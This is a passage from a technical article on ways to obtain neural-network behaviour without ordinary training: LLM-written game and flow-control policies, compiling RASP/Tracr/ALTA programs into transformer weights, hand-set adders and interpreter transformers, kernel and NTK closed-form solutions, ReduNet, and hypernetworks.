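| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) | 30.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) | 1,669 |

The time savings are less impressive than they look, because Kuang and colleagues mention a faster reinforcement-learning set-up that reaches about 450 in Breakout in 33 minutes. Their programs also had a lot of help. They received a list of objects with positions and speeds instead of raw pixels, and people had divided each policy into functions and written notes on the rules and on strategy, such as the value of digging tunnels through the bricks. In Pong, the score stayed at 7 until the model also received written feedback based on full games.

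In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, an overlapping team (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) later gave the trained networks the same object lists. The written programs still reached their own best scores in much less time, though those scores were better in some games than in others. The team also tested how much play the language model should see before each revision. Longer stretches worked better in four of eight games, and single steps worked better in the other four. On two data-prediction tasks, the team compared starting from one large function with starting from several small ones, and the best run came from a different starting point in each task. A person still has to make these choices, which the team compares to the starting weights, time horizon and batch size of ordinary training.

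The most careful comparison with trained policies is *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026), which applied Weng's method to 13 simulated fluid-dynamics problems, such as reducing drag on a cylinder. The written controllers had the same simulation budget as the trained ones and were compared with the best of three reinforcement-learning algorithms on each problem. They did better on eight problems, tied on two and did worse on three. The study barred controllers from using a copy of the simulator to look ahead, which is roughly what Weng's Ant policy does. OpenAI supported the experiments, and its agent was the main one used.

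In one of the wins, the controller reduced drag in a turbulent channel by nearly 40 per cent, against about 30 per cent for the best trained policy. Its central rule is short:

$$s = -0.264\,\hat{v} + 0.211\,\hat{u}$$

Here $\hat{u}$ and $\hat{v}$ are two velocity readings at a point near the wall, each rescaled relative to the average for that wall. The controller smooths $s$ across neighbouring points, subtracts the average and uses the result to drive the actuators. Because the controller has so few parts, the researchers could remove them one at a time. Removing the rescaling, for instance, reduced the score to between 0.02 and 0.05.

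On a cylinder problem, the best controller that used measurements from the whole flow scored −0.333, worse than one that used the ordinary sensors (−0.124) and a trained policy (about 0). This is only one problem, but the result fits Weng's view that complex perception is hard to handle with written code.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, compared seven AI agents with human programmers. They used 12 games from a Tsinghua University programming competition and 1,920 archived programs by its entrants. Each agent could play up to 128 test matches against chosen opponents and check its program against all the archived ones up to 16 times. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code, finished first in six games. No agent finished first in any of the other six, most of which had longer rules.

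Many revisions made the programs worse. In the game Dorado, the model GLM-5.3 rose from 41st place to 2nd, but two failed ideas along the way would have ranked it 46th and 43rd. Tripling the budget on four difficult games improved the best result in two and left it unchanged in the other two. The final ranking uses each agent's best result against the opponents it practised on, which may overstate how well the agent plays. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a similar benchmark, avoids this by scoring the chosen program on episodes that the agent never saw.

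None of these studies reran Weng's experiments, but a criticism of related work may apply to those experiments. In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues took nine problems from the paper on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs over many rounds. They asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best. This matched AlphaEvolve on two problems, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a strong open-source system, on eight. They suggest that some of the credit belongs to the people who set up the problems in a form that was easy to search. Weng's Breakout log shows particular faults leading to particular fixes, but he did not test whether drawing many fresh Breakout programs at the same cost and keeping the best would do as well.

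### What happens to the learning

The Breakout policy contains no trained weights, and nobody ran gradient descent to produce it, so to that extent the method replaces training. A new game doesn't require a training run, and the finished policy has no network, so it takes little compute to run and people can read it. Because the code is readable, developers can also test old abilities after each change and, in some cases, prove that the code is correct.

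The loop of trial, feedback and revision is still a search, and the agent that carries it out is a trained network. Its training supplied facts that a network learning Breakout from scratch would have to discover by playing, such as that balls bounce off walls at predictable angles. For Ant, the agent proposed a rhythmic gait, a standard idea in robotics, without a hint from Weng.

The Pong program of Kuang and colleagues grew from 49 lines to 131. If each of the 82 extra lines carried only 10 bits of information, they would multiply the time needed for a blind search such as Levin's by roughly $2^{820}$. A much shorter program might also have worked, but the language model found this one in 11 revisions because its training makes it far more likely to write sensible programs than senseless ones.

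Garnier and colleagues provide more direct evidence by running four agents on seven of their problems with the same prompts and simulation budget. The average score ranged from 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.13 for Codex with GPT-5.5, where 1 is roughly the level of the best trained policy. The agents' command-line tools also differed, but most of the gap probably comes from the models, and so from their training.

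*Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (2026) describes a more explicit transfer from a trained network to a program. It uses a search in which a language model writes and revises programs for scheduling-type problems. A separately trained policy indicates which action it would prefer in the situations each program reaches, and the search uses these preferences as extra feedback. The final program contains no network, although the language model and the policy that helped produce it are both trained networks.

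One could object that nobody calls XCON a trained system, even though its programmers had to learn their trade. The objection is fair if the aim is a program that people can inspect, because what the code does then matters more than where it came from. It doesn't help someone who wants to avoid training altogether, since no untrained system has written programs like these.

The training cost has also shifted from the controller to the language model that writes it. Codex cost an average of $11.90 per flow-control problem, which excludes the far larger cost of training GPT-5.5. Spreading the training cost over many tasks is reasonable, since the same model can write the next controller without further training.

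Some knowledge doesn't transfer from weights to code. Being able to recognise a dog doesn't enable a model, or a person, to write a short program that does so. Weng also expects code to become unreadable if an agent patches it for long enough without regularly simplifying it. He notes that 80 tangled lines can be harder to maintain than 500 well-organised ones.

Weng still sees a role for training. For robots, he suggests small trained networks for perception, written rules for safety limits and recovery, and a language model to revise the rules. Experience from running the rules would then become data for the next round of training.

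## Setting a network's weights by hand or by compiler

Researchers can also turn a written program into the weights of a neural network. This usually has no practical benefit, since the program runs faster on its own. They do it to find out what an architecture can compute, and to make networks they already understand, on which they can test methods for translating trained weights back into programs.

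### A programming language for transformers

Choosing weights one at a time is slow and easy to get wrong. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

A RASP program works on sequences of the same length as the input. Two of them come built in: `tokens` is the input itself, and `indices` is the list of positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. The program builds new sequences from these with three kinds of operation:

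- An elementwise operation changes each position separately, like a transformer's per-position layers.
- `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. The marks correspond to an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` averages a sequence over the marked positions, as attention does with its value vectors.

There are no loops whose length depends on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers.

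Three lines are enough to calculate, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x    = (tokens == "x")
earlier = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_x  = aggregate(earlier, is_x)
```

On the input x a x x, the first line gives 1, 0, 1, 1. The second marks, for each position, that position and all the ones before it. The third averages the 1s and 0s over the marked positions, which means giving each of them the same attention weight:

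| Current position | Weight on 0 (x) | Weight on 1 (a) | Weight on 2 (x) | Weight on 3 (x) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (x) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (a) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 (x) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 (x) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. It takes six steps:

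1. Trace the program to find which operations depend on which.
2. List the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length.
3. Translate each operation separately. A `select` and `aggregate` pair becomes an attention head, and an elementwise operation becomes a per-position layer.
4. Assign these pieces to layers, so that every value is ready before another piece needs it.
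5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream, the running sum that the layers read from and add to.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

For the fraction program, the residual stream has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve of them describe the input, with a separate slot for each possible token and each possible position. For the third token of x a x x, the slots for "x" and for position 2 contain a 1, and the other token and position slots contain a 0. The last two slots, for `is_x` and `frac_x`, start at 0. Because no two variables share a slot, a layer can write one variable without changing the others.

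The first per-position layer only has to put a 1 in the `is_x` slot wherever the "x" slot has one. The next attention head needs a score for every pair of positions. Exactly one position slot contains a 1, so the matrix that compares queries with keys works as a lookup table, where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Tracr enters 1 where $j \le i$ and 0 elsewhere, then multiplies every entry by 100 to make the attention sharp.

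Tracr also puts a start marker before the input and gives it a score halfway between the two, which is 50 after the multiplication. At the last x, the four real tokens each score 100, so the marker gets $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, times as much weight as each of them. Each real token therefore gets almost exactly a quarter of the weight. The head reads the tokens' `is_x` values and writes the average, $(1+0+1+1)/4 = 3/4$, in the `frac_x` slot.

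The marker is there because attention weights must add up to 1, whereas a RASP program can select nothing. In that case, the marker gets all the weight. Tracr also uses the marker to count, because attention computes averages rather than totals. To sort the list 7, 2, 5, a program can count how many numbers are smaller than each one. The counts are 2, 0 and 1, which are also the numbers' places in the sorted list, starting from 0. For the 7, a head attends equally to the two smaller numbers and the marker, so the marker gets a weight of 1/3. The next layer calculates $1/(1/3) - 1 = 2$, and a second head moves the 7 to place 2.

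Some RASP operations are harder to translate, such as making a head attend wherever either of two conditions holds. Adding the two score tables gives 1 where one condition holds and 2 where both do, so after the multiplication by 100, the head attends only to the 2s. Lindner and colleagues prove that no choice of scores solves this in general when the two conditions use separate variables. The programmer can combine the variables first, but the combined variable needs a slot for every pair of values.

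*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that compiled networks often have more layers than they need and a much wider residual stream than trained transformers. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer numbers while keeping the other weights fixed. The fraction program worked about as well with 6 numbers per position as with 14. The compressed sorting program got nearly every answer right, but even this limited training changed how it worked. It stored each number's target place as a single quantity, while the original had a separate slot for each place.

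*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a related language and compiler that add loops, which apply the same layer repeatedly, and a more compact way of storing rules. One ALTA program computes parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. On the input 1 0 1, the first pass combines the first two bits, giving 1 for odd. The second pass combines that result with the last bit, giving 0 for even.

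Tracr stores a function of several variables as a table with an entry for every combination of values. Checking whether a five-letter string is on a list of 1,000 words would take $26^5$ entries, or about 12 million. ALTA needs only one rule per word. One ALTA program solves SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables could combine in more than $10^{60}$ ways, but the compiled network uses fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its per-position layers. The network got every SCAN example right, though the longest need up to 512 layers.

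### The smallest network that adds

AdderBoard, the addition contest that Papailiopoulos maintains, began when he asked two coding agents to each train the smallest transformer they could that adds ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Claude Code's transformer had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. Other people soon built smaller ones. In the April 2026 table, the smallest trained network has 62 parameters and the smallest hand-set one has 10. The table does not include two smaller networks that have passed the same tests, a trained one with 57 parameters from *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) and Ganesan's with five.

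#### How one entry works

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains an entry with 36 hand-set parameters. The entry stores the whole sum as a single number and then reads off the digits, without a separate carry step.

First it has to line up the digits, so that hundreds go with hundreds. In the input, both numbers are padded with zeros to the same length and written with the largest place first. An attention head then uses ALiBi, a standard technique that lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance from the current position. The entry sets the slope to $\log 10$, so each extra step of distance divides the weight by ten. The head attends to the start marker, the plus sign and the equals sign, which are spaced 11 positions apart. The weights fall by powers of ten across the first number, reset at the plus sign, and fall the same way across the second, so digits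 in the same column get the same power of ten.

(Ordinary attention would not do this, because its weights add up to 1. If every score falls by the same amount, the weights stay the same. The entry uses a variant with an extra 1 in the denominator, which lets all the weights shrink together.)

The second layer attends equally to every position, so it averages the digits, each multiplied by its power of ten. Multiplying the average by the number of positions would give the sum, but the network can't easily multiply. Instead, it divides the candidate answers by the number of positions, which leads to the same choice. Digits of the answer that the network has already written count as negative, so the total is always what remains to be written.

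A smaller example is 57 + 68, where the total is 50 + 7 + 60 + 8 = 125. For the hundreds place, the network compares 125/100 = 1.25 with 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, one candidate for each digit from 0 upwards. The nearest is 1.5, so it writes 1. Subtracting 100 leaves 25, and for the tens place 25/10 = 2.5 exactly matches the candidate for 2. Subtracting 20 leaves 5, which is equally far from 4.5 and 5.5, so in the last place the network has to round up to 5.5, the candidate for 5.

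The carry from 7 + 8 doesn't need a separate step, but this requires one number to hold all 11 digits of the answer. Standard 32-bit numbers are accurate to about seven digits, so the entry uses 64-bit ones.

#### What counts as a parameter

AdderBoard counts distinct parameters, so a value that appears in several places counts once. It counts position encodings only if they are learned. Zarechnev's network uses the same block of ten weights for three purposes, so the block adds ten to the total instead of thirty.

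Small changes to these conventions change the parameter count a lot. The 36-parameter entry would have 95 parameters if every non-zero weight counted, according to its author. Reusing some of the embedding values would lower the total to 28. With more standard position encodings, it could fall to about 22, or about 12 if the embeddings didn't count. *TinyAdder* contains a 9-parameter adder, which its author admits in a comment stretches the rules.

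A designer can also put information in the architecture instead of the weights. The slope of $\log 10$ builds in the use of base ten, and the entry's author concedes that it should arguably count toward the score. A score of 10 therefore doesn't mean that ten numbers are enough to describe addition. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete program, would also include the code for the architecture.

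Other rules stop ordinary code from doing the network's computation. The network must contain attention and write its answer one token at a time. The software that runs it must also be able to run a different transformer on a different task. Otherwise, a contestant could track the carry in Python and leave the network almost nothing to do.

### Computers built into weights

The weights can also implement a whole computer that runs any program it receives, within the limits of its memory. In 2023, Angeliki Giannou and colleagues did this with a looped transformer, which feeds its output back in as its next input. Each pass through its ten layers carried out one SUBLEQ instruction, which subtracts one memory value from another and jumps to a given place in the program if the result is zero or less.

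With unlimited memory, this single instruction is enough to run any program. For example, a program can add $x$ to $y$ by subtracting $x$ from a memory cell that contains 0, which gives $-x$, and then subtracting that from $y$, which gives $y + x$.

#### Loom

In *Loom*, Turkcan (2026) extended the design to 22 instructions and reduced it to eight layers. Loom keeps its entire state in a grid of 155 rows and 1,024 columns. Each column holds a memory value, an instruction or temporary data. The weights stay the same for every program.

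The first layer fetches the next instruction by comparing its address with the address of each column. Each address is ten bits, stored as −1 or +1. Multiplying two addresses bit by bit and summing the results gives 10 for a perfect match and 8 if one bit differs. After sharpening, a column with one wrong bit gets about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ times the weight of the right one. The second and third layers read the values the instruction needs, the fourth subtracts, and the fifth writes the result to memory. The sixth and seventh choose the next instruction. The eighth rounds the stored bits back to exactly −1 or +1, so that small errors don't build up over thousands of steps.

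All 22 instructions share one subtraction layer. Loom adds $c$ to $b$ by calculating $b - (-c)$, and copies a value by subtracting 0 from it. Turkcan proved that this layer is correct for all exact inputs, and checked it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. The evidence for the rest of the machine is weaker but still good. The machine passed 111 tests and gave the same results as an ordinary interpreter on every program tried.

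Loom's default version has about 4.7 million parameters, of which 99.9 per cent are zero. A compiler translates a subset of the C programming language into Loom's instructions, and a Sudoku solver takes 284 of them. But Loom is very slow, running only about 100 instructions a second on an Nvidia RTX 4080 graphics card. A simple Snake game needs about 84 instructions for each update, which would take most of a second. For interactive demonstrations, Turkcan provides a faster mode that runs the instructions without the transformer.

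#### Percepta's interpreter

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) presents a different design, from the company Percepta. Its transformer contains an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction format that web browsers can run and C compilers can produce. The transformer takes in the program as tokens and writes out each step of the calculation as more tokens. Turkcan reports that the transformer has seven layers, 36 numbers per position and 18 attention heads.

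The record of a long calculation can reach millions of tokens, and the transformer has to find the right earlier entry at every step. Percepta makes this faster by using keys with only two numbers. One such scheme gives position $j$ the key $(2j, -j^2)$. To look up position $i$, the query is $(i, 1)$, and the score is

$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2$$

The score is highest when $j = i$. For $i = 5$, positions 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. Because the scores rise to a single peak and then fall, software can find the peak without checking every position. The time per lookup grows with the logarithm of the record's length, so going from a thousand entries to a million doubles it.

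*The Internalization of Computation*, a commentary on the demonstration, reports that the system ran at 33,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor and solved a very hard Sudoku in under three minutes. That token rate is far higher than Loom's instruction rate, though a token and a Loom instruction are different units of work.

*Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a post on austegard.com, describes an independent attempt to rebuild the system. Percepta's post contained no code or weights, so a software architect had Claude Code work from the description. This produced a transformer with 12 instructions and 964 parameters, which matched an ordinary interpreter token for token on every test program. With 50,000 entries, the fast lookup was 35 times quicker than checking them all. This is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't test Percepta's own interpreter or its reported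 speed.

A language model can already call a normal interpreter, which would usually be quicker than running one inside the model. According to the same post, the main argument for building one in is that training could then adjust the rest of the model by passing gradients back through the interpreter's calculation. That may be hard in practice, because attention sharp enough for exact lookups has gradients close to zero.

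### Representable is not the same as learnable

Constructing weights that carry out an algorithm proves that the architecture can represent it. If someone has constructed a transformer that adds ten-digit numbers, a trained transformer's failure at that task can't be due to a limit shared by all transformers. But the construction doesn't show that training would ever find those weights.

Training may tend to find algorithms that are short in RASP. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a restricted version of RASP to study when transformers can handle longer inputs than they saw in training. They tended to succeed on tasks with short programs and fail on others. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) cautions that a short program does not necessarily make a task easy to learn. A large transformer with random starting weights probably mixes many computations together, and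 training may take a long time to find one worth strengthening.

#### Why training misses parity

Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, using strings of up to 20 bits for training and strings of 21 to 40 bits for testing. They wrote three ALTA programs for the task:

- The first goes through the string bit by bit, using each bit's absolute position to find its neighbour.
- The second also goes bit by bit but uses relative positions, such as "one to the left".
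- The third counts all the 1s at once and then looks up whether the total is odd or even.

All three compiled networks got every test string right. To see what could be learned from the training data alone, Shaw and colleagues removed every part of each program that made no difference to the training answers. The first program lost its entries for positions beyond the twentieth, so it failed on longer strings. The second lost nothing it needed and still worked at every length. The third lost its entries for totals above 20, so it could handle a string of 30 bits with 12 ones, but not a string with 25 ones.

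A theorem in the paper explains why the missing entries matter. If removing a rule changes no answer on the training data, some of the weights for that rule can change without raising the training loss, so the data does not favour their correct values. If every rule is necessary, the compiled weights are at a local optimum, where slightly changing any single weight raises the loss. Training could settle at that optimum if it got there, but it may never reach it.

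Shaw and colleagues then trained the per-position layers of networks to copy the programs' intermediate steps, and compiled the rest of each network. These networks succeeded and failed in the same places as the cut-down programs. The method needs an existing program whose steps the network can copy, so it doesn't help with a task that nobody can program.

Trained only on inputs and answers, every version of the network behaved like the third program, though some had enough layers to represent the second, which would have worked on longer strings. The second program is also simpler by one measure, with 7 necessary rules against 31. Training seems to have favoured the method that needs the fewest layers.

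The same thing happened on SCAN. The training examples were enough to determine all the rules needed for the test, yet transformers with as many as 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers did poorly. More data of the same kind might not help on these tasks, because the existing data already support the right algorithm but training produces a different one.

#### How far better training can close the gap

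Failed training runs are weaker evidence than failed proofs, since someone may find a better set-up. The austegard.com project also tried to train its interpreter instead of compiling it. The network learned to fetch the right numbers but struggled to add them, and its best version got 39 of 50 test programs completely right. The post attributes this difficulty to gradient descent, but AdderBoard's entrants have trained networks with fewer than 100 parameters to add, so the project's set-up was probably part of the cause.

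Such details mattered a great deal for Zarechnev's network. An earlier version learned to add from only about one in ten random starting points. Training worked from all three starting points tried when it used many more sums with long carries early on, then phased them out on a fixed schedule. Zarechnev also helped training find a solution by borrowing a way of linking queries and keys from an entry whose weights were set by hand.

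Zarechnev calls the ratio between the sizes of trained and hand-set adders the "discoverability gap". He put it at 1.43 by dividing the 57 parameters of a trained adder by the roughly 40 of the smallest hand-set adders he knew of. Using the 10-parameter entry instead gives 5.7. The ratio is not very reliable, because the networks have different architectures and the rules for counting parameters favour some designs over others.

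Training may be unable to find some hand-set solutions. The 36-parameter entry's author doubts that training could find that one, because its very large output scores would probably make training unstable and hardly anyone trains with 64-bit numbers.

### A compiled network needs a program

A compiled network can do only what its source program does, apart from small numerical errors. It therefore doesn't help with tasks like recognising cats, for which nobody knows how to write the program. The person who hand-coded the 36-parameter adder said, "I can hand code this one but not the one for writing poetry." Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, and Lindner and colleagues think nobody is ever likely to compile a full one with Tracr. RASP and ALTA programs also produce one definite output for each input, whereas a language model has to give probabilities.

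Compiled parts could still be useful inside trained networks. Turkcan suggests adding exact traffic rules to a vision system, so that the rules don't depend on what the system learned. A rule to stop for pedestrians would run correctly every time, but the trained part of the network would still have to recognise the pedestrian.

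## Computing or generating weights without a training run

When people have examples but no program to compile, a formula can sometimes produce a finished model directly from the examples. Such a formula, called a closed-form solution, gives the result of training without the steps in between.

### Formulas that replace training

The one-weight network has a closed-form solution, because its loss is lowest where the slope is zero. For data points $(x_i, y_i)$ the slope is $\sum_i x_i(wx_i - y_i)$. Setting this to zero for the points $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ gives

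$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4}{1^2 + 2^2} = \frac{10}{5} = 2$$

This method, least squares, also handles many weights, provided the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Write the inputs of each example as a row of a matrix $X$ and the right answers as a list $y$. Setting every weight's slope to zero gives the normal equations, one for each weight:

$$X^\top X\, w = X^\top y$$

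A computer can solve these equations directly, with no step size or starting point to choose, because the weights never multiply one another. If a second weight follows the first, so that the output is $w_2 w_1 x$, the slope for $w_1$ becomes $5w_2(w_1w_2 - 2)$, and the equations are no longer linear. This case is still easy to solve, since any two weights with a product of 2 will work. But nobody has a general formula for several layers with non-linear functions between them.

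Kernel regression can fit curves while keeping the equations linear. It converts each input into a fixed list of features, such as $x$ and $x^2$, and then uses a weighted sum of those. The calculation doesn't need the features themselves, only a kernel $k(x, x')$, which measures how similar two inputs are by multiplying their features pairwise and adding up the results. The prediction is

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, k(x, x_i), \qquad a = K^{-1}y$$

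where $K$ contains the kernel value for every pair of training examples. With the features 1 and $x$, the kernel is $1 + xx'$. The two data points then give

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input 3, the kernel values are 4 and 7, so the prediction is $-2 \times 4 + 2 \times 7 = 6$, which is correct.

The size of $K$ depends on the number of examples, not the number of features, which can be infinite. But the model has to keep its training examples, because it compares every new input with them.

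### Very wide networks

A neural network normally learns its own features, so kernel regression seems a poor description of it. But Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the description becomes exact as the layers of a network become infinitely wide. The kernel in question is

$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\, \frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}$$

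Here $\theta_p$ is one of the weights, and $\partial f(x)/\partial \theta_p$ is how fast the output for $x$ changes as that weight changes. The kernel is large when correcting the output for $x'$ also changes the output for $x$ a lot. In an ordinary network, these rates change as the weights change, so the kernel doesn't stay fixed and the formula doesn't apply.

In a very wide network, the weights barely need to move. Jacot and colleagues divide the sum that enters each unit by the square root of the number of units feeding into it. With one hidden layer of $n$ units, moving one output weight by $\delta$ therefore changes the output by around $\delta/\sqrt{n}$. Moving all $n$ of them by $\delta$ in the helpful direction changes it by about $n \times \delta/\sqrt{n} = \delta\sqrt{n}$. To change the output by 1, each weight must move by about 0.1 with 100 units, but only 0.001 with a million.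 The starting weights are typically around 1, so the output's rates of change with respect to the weights stay almost constant. The randomness of the starting weights also averages out, so the kernel depends only on the depth, the non-linear function and the spread of the starting weights.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, give the trained output for squared error, very small steps and a network whose outputs start at zero:

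$$f^*(x) = \big(\Theta(x, x_1), \dots, \Theta(x, x_N)\big)\, H^{-1} y$$

$H$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of the $N$ training examples, so this is the kernel regression formula again. They also proved that a finite network makes nearly the same predictions if it is wide enough.

#### Cost and accuracy

The matrix $H$ has $N^2$ entries, and solving the equations directly takes time proportional to $N^3$, so doubling the data takes four times the memory and eight times the computing time. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a kernel for 5 million examples that filled about 100 terabytes of disk. Even for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, calculating one of the better kernels takes around 300 hours on a graphics processor.

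Adlam and colleagues solved the equations with conjugate gradients, a method that approaches the solution in steps, rather than directly. At this scale, then, the formula defines the answer, but computing it still takes an iterative search. The search is much more reliable than training because the problem has a single bowl-shaped loss and needs little tuning.

On CIFAR-10, Arora and colleagues reached 77 per cent accuracy, about five or six points below the same architecture trained without the usual refinements. Adlam and colleagues later enlarged the training set 20 times with altered copies of the images, such as mirror images, and compared their kernels with published results for trained networks of the same types:

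| Type of network | Kernel formula | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, without pooling | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 91.2% | 96.0% |

In the last row, the formula makes more than twice as many mistakes as the trained network. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the trained networks come from other papers, which used their own settings. Kernels do better where data are scarcer. On a protein-design benchmark with at most 284,000 examples, they beat the best reported results on three of six tests.

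#### Features that stay put

The likeliest reason for the gap is that the features stay fixed. Jacot and colleagues note that each hidden unit changes less during training as the network gets wider, although the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. A unit that starts out responding to a random pattern of pixels ends up responding to nearly the same pattern. In an ordinary image network, it might have become an edge detector. The kernel fixes which images count as similar before anyone has looked at the data. (Other theories cover networks whose features do change, but they rarely give a formula for the finished network.)

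### Building layers from an objective

ReduNet, which Kwan Ho Ryan Chan and colleagues introduced in 2021, calculates its weights one layer at a time, and its features change from layer to layer. Its objective, called rate reduction, is roughly the number of bits needed to describe all the examples together, minus the number needed to describe each class separately:

$$\Delta R = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det\Big(I + \tfrac{d}{n\epsilon^2} ZZ^\top\Big) - \sum_j \tfrac{n_j}{2n} \log_2\det\Big(I + \tfrac{d}{n_j\epsilon^2} Z_jZ_j^\top\Big)$$

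The columns of $Z$ are the feature vectors of the $n$ examples, $Z_j$ holds the $n_j$ vectors of class $j$, $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and $\epsilon$ sets the precision of the description. With $d = 2$ and $\epsilon = 1$, if two examples from different classes have vectors of length 1 that point the same way, both terms equal 0.79 and $\Delta R$ is 0. If the vectors are at right angles, the first term rises to 1 and $\Delta R$ is 0.21. Raising $\Delta R$ therefore pushes the classes into different directions.

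Each layer moves the training examples a short distance in the direction that raises $\Delta R$. A formula gives the matrices that produce this movement, and these become the layer's weights. One forward pass over the labelled data builds the whole network. A new image has no label, so the network uses the same matrices to estimate its class at each layer.

ReduNet sets its weights without gradient descent, but each of its layers performs one step of gradient ascent. Its published tests used small networks and simple data such as handwritten digits. The constructed networks labelled most digits correctly but weren't meant to compete with the best networks produced by training.

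Yaodong Yu and colleagues extended the idea to transformers in 2023 with CRATE. They derived the form of its layers from a similar objective. In each layer, an attention-like step compresses the vectors, and the next step sets most of their entries to zero. The derivation doesn't specify which directions in the data to compress onto, so CRATE learns those by ordinary training. On ImageNet, a trained CRATE model with 22.8 million weights labelled 70.8 per cent of photographs correctly, against 72.4 per cent for a standard vision transformer of about the same size.

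### Networks that output other networks' weights

The methods described so far all use data from the task itself. A generator network, once trained on many related tasks, can instead produce another network's weights from only a description of the task. Such generators are usually called hypernetworks, after *HyperNetworks*, a 2017 paper by David Ha and colleagues. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) traces the idea to a 1992 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a slow network learns to set the weights of a fast one.

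For the one-weight network, a hypernetwork could take in the word "double" or "triple" and output 2 or 3. To train it, a developer runs the generated network on some inputs, measures the error, and passes the slope of the error back through the generated weights to the hypernetwork. In *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues train a hypernetwork this way. The user names a prime number $p$, and the hypernetwork outputs a network that computes $(a + b) \bmod p$, the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by $p$.

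Generators can also learn from trained networks. *NeuroGen* (2025) pretrains a language model on saved weights before using it to generate new ones. The position paper *Position* proposes treating saved weights as a kind of data, like text or images, and argues that generated weights often match fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of the compute. That comparison omits the compute used to train the saved networks that generators can learn from, which the paper counts in the millions.

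#### From program text to a network

A neural surrogate is a network that imitates an existing program. *Turaco* (2023) explains that a surrogate can run on different hardware from the original and in bounded time. *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs* (2021) describes a surrogate of llvm-mca, a tool that estimates how quickly a processor will run a piece of code. The surrogate had to be as fast as possible while keeping its average error within 10 per cent.

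Developers normally train a surrogate on the inputs and outputs of one program. In 2024, Logan Weber and colleagues trained a hypernetwork on many C programs to generate a surrogate's weights from the text of a new program. They called this neural surrogate compilation. Further training from these weights needed 4.3 to 7.3 times fewer passes over the data than training from random weights. Unlike Tracr, which translates a program exactly, the hypernetwork only predicts weights that should approximate the program's behaviour.

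#### Program-as-Weights

Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, replace the program text with a description in ordinary language. They have in mind what they call fuzzy functions, such as deciding whether an email is urgent, which are easy to describe but tedious to write as rules. Their system works in three stages:

1. An ordinary language model with 4 billion weights rewrites the description more clearly and adds a few examples.
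2. A second model of the same size, which has had special training, reads both versions and outputs an adapter, a set of about 38.5 million extra weights.
3. A small language model with 0.6 billion weights, the interpreter, runs the function with the adapter attached and the rewritten description in its prompt. Its own weights never change.

The second model doesn't choose 38.5 million numbers separately. It mixes 64 fixed patterns for each type of weight matrix, so it has to choose only the proportions:

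$$A = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \alpha_n A_n$$

Here $A_n$ is a pattern that all functions share and $\alpha_n$ is its proportion in the new function. The proportions number about 25,000 across the whole interpreter. The rest of the adapter comes from the patterns, which the system learned beforehand.

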